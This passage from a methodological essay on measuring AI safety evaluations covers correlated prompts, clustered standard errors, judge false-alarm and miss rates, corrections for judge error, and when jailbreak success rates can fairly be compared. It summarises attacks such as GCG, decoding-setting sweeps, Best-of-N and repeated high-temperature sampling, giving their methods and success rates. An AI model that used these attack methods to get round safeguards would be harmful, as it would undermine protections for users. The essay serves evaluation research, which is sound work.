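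$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{DEFF}}.$$

The 1,600 prompts that Hu and colleagues used for training came in 100 groups of 16, one group for each harmful response. In a test set grouped the same way, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the design effect would be 8.5, so the 1,600 prompts would give about as much information as 188 independent ones. Doubling the number of groups would raise this effective sample size to 376, while doubling the size of every group would raise it only to 194, and no number of extra rewordings per group could raise it above 200.

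Correlations can be much higher than 0.5. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, has about 45 questions built from each rule, and results on questions from the same rule have an average correlation of about 0.90. The design effect is about 40, so the benchmark is equivalent to only about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this widens the 95% interval for a score of 75% from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points.

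Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 clean results are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence, and that AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is therefore large enough. The calculation assumes roughly independent trials. If the 520 prompts came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 95 independent prompts, too few to rule out a 1% harm rate at that confidence.

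Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which don't require a separate estimate of $\rho$. The evaluator adds up the deviations from the average within each group before squaring them:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i \in g}(h_i - \hat F)\Big)^2}.$$

Suppose all 16 prompts fail in five of the 100 groups, and none fail in the others. The estimated failure rate is 5%, with an ordinary standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. The clustered standard error is 2.2 points, the same as if only one prompt from each group had been tested. Miller found that the clustered error was three times the ordinary one on a reading test with several questions about each passage, and nearly twice the ordinary one on a set of maths problems translated into several languages.

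Clustered standard errors are reliable only with many groups. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model of the groups for small samples. The formula also gives a standard error of zero when there are no failures. In that case, an evaluator can count each group as a single draw. If 100 independently drawn groups contain no failures, the failure rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence, whatever the correlation within groups. Treating the 1,600 prompts in those groups as independent would lower this bound to about 0.19%.

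### Splitting by wording or by request

Dependence also affects tests of a forecast. Angell and colleagues split their data at random, which put different wordings of the same requests in both sets, yet they describe the deployment set as unseen queries.

Splitting wordings at random can make a forecast look much more accurate than it is. As an extreme case, suppose one of the 309 requests is dangerous in all 25 wordings and the rest are safe. If the evaluator splits the wordings at random, each set almost always gets some dangerous ones, so the evaluation set correctly predicts danger in the deployment set. If the evaluator instead assigns whole requests, with 30% going to the evaluation set, the dangerous request can be in only one set. The forecast then misses the danger 70% of the time and predicts danger that isn't there the other 30%.

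Real requests are less uniform than this, but a claim about new requests still rests on far fewer independent draws than a claim about new wordings. The evaluation set contained about 2,300 wordings of at most 309 requests. If no wording had exceeded a danger threshold, the zero-failure rule would put the share of dangerous prompts below 0.13% for new wordings of the same requests, but only below about 1% for new requests.

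The forecast formula also assumes that future prompts are independent. Under that assumption, if 1% of prompts are dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous prompt among 100 is 63%. If all wordings of a request are equally dangerous, the chance could be as low as 1% for one person who rewords a single request 100 times.

### False alarms and missed harm

A judge can flag a response correctly or by mistake. Let $s$ be its sensitivity, the share of harmful responses that it flags, and let $f$ be its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless responses that it flags. The observed failure rate is then, on average,

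$$F_{\text{obs}} = sF + f(1-F).$$

If the true rate of harmful responses is 0.00001, a million responses contain about ten harmful ones. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.001 flags about nine of them, along with about 1,000 harmless ones. The observed rate is therefore about 0.001009, roughly 100 times too high, even though the judge classifies about 99.9% of responses correctly.

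Harm that the judge misses lowers the observed rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the two errors cancel when the true rate is $f/(f+1-s)$, which is about 1% in this example. The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below that value and too low when it is above.

Missed harm matters most when the judge flags nothing. Since the observed rate $F_{\text{obs}}$ is at least $sF$, dividing an upper bound on it by the sensitivity $s$ gives an upper bound on the true rate $F$. After 3,000 responses with no flags, the bound is 0.1% for a perfect judge but 0.5% for one with a sensitivity of 0.2. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a real case in which the judge of a customer-service system reported no failures in a batch. Without human labels to establish the judge's sensitivity, that result gives no bound on the true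 rate.

### How often judges are wrong

Several recent studies have compared judges with human raters on responses to harmful requests. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested a classifier trained for the HarmBench benchmark and three small general-purpose models. *ATTCK-R* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on jailbreak conversations. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked its judge on attacks that vary tense and language, and *SARSteer* (2025) checked its judge on responses from models that take audio input.

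Published error rates don't always have the same denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports 3.7% false positives, but that is ten mistakes out of all 270 responses. Only about 75 of those responses were harmless, so the false-alarm rate was about 13%. The table puts all the results on the same footing, with most of the rates recalculated from the published figures:

| Judge | Responses | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed |
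|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier (Gao) | 596 | 16% | 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (Gao) | 596 | 13% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Gao) | 596 | 0.9% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (Gao) | 596 | 0.6% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (*ATTCK-R*) | 300 | 12% | 15% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | 13% | 13% |
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 14% | 2% |

Gao's four judges scored the same set of responses. Human raters found 45% of them harmful, while the judges would have put the figure at 53%, 36%, 8% and 3%. Adding one sentence of refusal before a harmful response reversed between 39% and 88% of the general-purpose judges' correct verdicts. Larger judges may do better, and Gao didn't tune the instructions for the judges tested.

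*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* concludes that its success rates are lower bounds because the judge's false negatives outnumbered its false positives. That was true of the labelled sample, where about 72% of responses were harmful. But at the error rates in the table, the two kinds of error cancel when about 50% of responses are harmful, so the same judge would overestimate the harm rate of a model that fails less often than that.

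In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human raters labelled only responses that the StrongREJECT judge had already scored as harmful. Of 6,642 such responses, from four models under five kinds of attack, they found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 78% of the judge's flags were false alarms. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but it also says that the counts fall as the ratings become more harmful.) The raters weren't especially strict about what counted as harmful, since they included partial compliance even if the information was wrong.

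Four other judges then rated a balanced subset of these responses and did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier, for example, correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unmodified requests. A second judge is therefore a poor check on the first one's flags. These results don't show that judges guess at random in ordinary testing, because the first judge had already removed the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. Each judge also did much worse than usual on responses that all the others got wrong.

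Asking the same judge again helps even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one item by the same model were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

### The worst of many samples

An attack that succeeds if the judge flags any of $N$ responses gives the judge $N$ chances to make a mistake. If every response is harmless and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

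$$1 - (1-f)^N.$$

With a false-alarm rate of 0.001, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63% for 1,000 harmless responses and almost 100% for 10,000. Picking the highest-scoring response has the same effect, since a high score can come from real harm or from a mistake by the judge. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest raw success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flags that human raters confirmed.

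A false-alarm rate measured on difficult responses shouldn't be applied to easy ones, though. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses from Olmo-3-7B to each request, the judge flagged none of the responses for 82% of the requests. If the false-alarm rate had been the same for every request, it couldn't have been much above 0.00002. Most of those responses were probably plain refusals. The rate might be far higher for responses that discuss a dangerous subject without helping, which are more common when the model is under attack.

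Collecting several flagged responses for each request makes a false success less likely. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one of ten flagged responses is harmful. But a judge that misreads one response to a request may misread similar ones, so a person should read some of the flagged responses.

### Correcting the rate

Solving the equation for the observed rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

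$$\hat F = \frac{F_{\text{obs}} - f}{s - f}.$$

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction requires the judge to be better than guessing, so $s$ must be greater than $f$. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when $s$ and $f$ are close. For Qwen2.5-3B in the table, they differ by only about 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate changes the corrected rate by about 19 points.

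The evaluator estimates $s$ and $f$ from a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have also labelled. The judge must have the same error rates on the calibration set as on the test. The share of harmful responses can differ, and Lee and colleagues prefer this correction to several alternatives for that reason. If the calibration set has $m_1$ harmful and $m_0$ harmless responses, and the test has $n$ independent responses, the variance is approximately

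$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat F) \approx \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{F_{\text{obs}}(1-F_{\text{obs}})}{n} + (1-F)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + F^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right].$$

In their simulations, with 1,000 test responses and 200 calibration responses, intervals based on this formula contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals that ignored the judge's errors almost never did.

When harm is rare, the middle term is hard to make small. In the example with a true rate of 0.00001, people would have to label about 12 million harmless responses to bring the standard error down to the size of the true rate, however large the test itself was. Having people read every response the judge flags is far easier. In a million responses, the judge flags about 1,009, of which nine are harmful. Dividing nine by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives an estimate of ten harmful responses per million.

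This removes the false alarms but still depends on the judge's sensitivity, which is hard to measure when harmful responses are scarce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used human labels only for flagged responses, so its corrected success rates don't account for harm the judge missed.

Gao proposes multiplying the observed rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. This correction is simple, but it works only if the test has about the same share of harmful responses as the calibration set. The HarmBench classifier's precision was 0.835 when 45% of responses were harmful. With the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, its precision would be about 0.06 if 1% were harmful.

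Evaluators can allow for judge errors and dependent samples together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a judge to compare reviews of scientific papers. It resamples whole papers 10,000 times. Each time, it also redraws the judge's sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate) to reflect the limited calibration data, then applies the correction for judge errors. The spread of the results gives the interval. For safety tests, the evaluator would resample whole requests instead of papers.

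### When attack success rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when a difference in attack success rate (ASR) shows that one system is safer or that one attack is stronger. They treat each ASR as an estimate of a probability, which they define using a threat model and a rule for combining several attempts at one request. The threat model specifies what counts as success, the distribution of harmful requests, and conditions such as the attacker's access and resources.

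A comparison of ASRs is meaningful if comparing the underlying probabilities would support the claim (conceptual coherence) and each ASR is a valid measurement of its probability (measurement validity).

Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B. An attack that varies the decoding settings had an ASR of 0.89, while GCG, which searches for a string to add to the prompt, had an ASR of 0.31. But the first attack sampled eight responses at each of 49 settings and kept the best of the 392, while GCG sampled one response to its final prompt. With 392 tries, a request with a harm probability of 0.01 yields at least one harmful response 98% of the time. A fairer test would give GCG 392 tries too, using the prompts from earlier steps of its search.

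Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repeated sampling without a jailbreak. They sent 160 unmodified requests from another study to Llama 2 7B and took 50 responses to each at a temperature of 2. At least one response was judged harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88% with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap isn't exact, but a new attack should clearly beat repeated sampling before anyone attributes its success to its design.

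Measurement can also fail when the test requests don't clearly violate policy. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities in the same set and considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two acceptable. A high ASR on these requests is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

It can also fail because of the judge, even when the judge is equally accurate on both systems. In their example, two systems each give harmful responses half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16 on the first system, the expected ASR is 0.46. If it has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3 on the second, the expected ASR is 0.60. The second system looks much less safe only because the judge makes different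 errors on it.

Such differences occur in practice. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, chance-corrected agreement between the judge Llama Guard and human raters was 0.83 for responses from Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.12 for Qwen3-8B. The measured ASR also depends on which judge is used. When Feng and colleagues made 1,000 random text changes per request against Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR was 97.6% under one judge and 88.0% under another. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and attack.

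Studies that use the same judge may define harm differently. With the StrongREJECT judge, Angell and colleagues count scores of at least 0.75 as harmful, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts scores above 0.5. These rules are identical if the judge scores in steps of 0.25, as Angell and colleagues describe. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes the score as any number from 0 to 1. If so, a response that scores 0.6 is harmful only under the second rule. Lowering the cut-off can raise both the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, so a correction calibrated at one cut-off may be wrong at the other.
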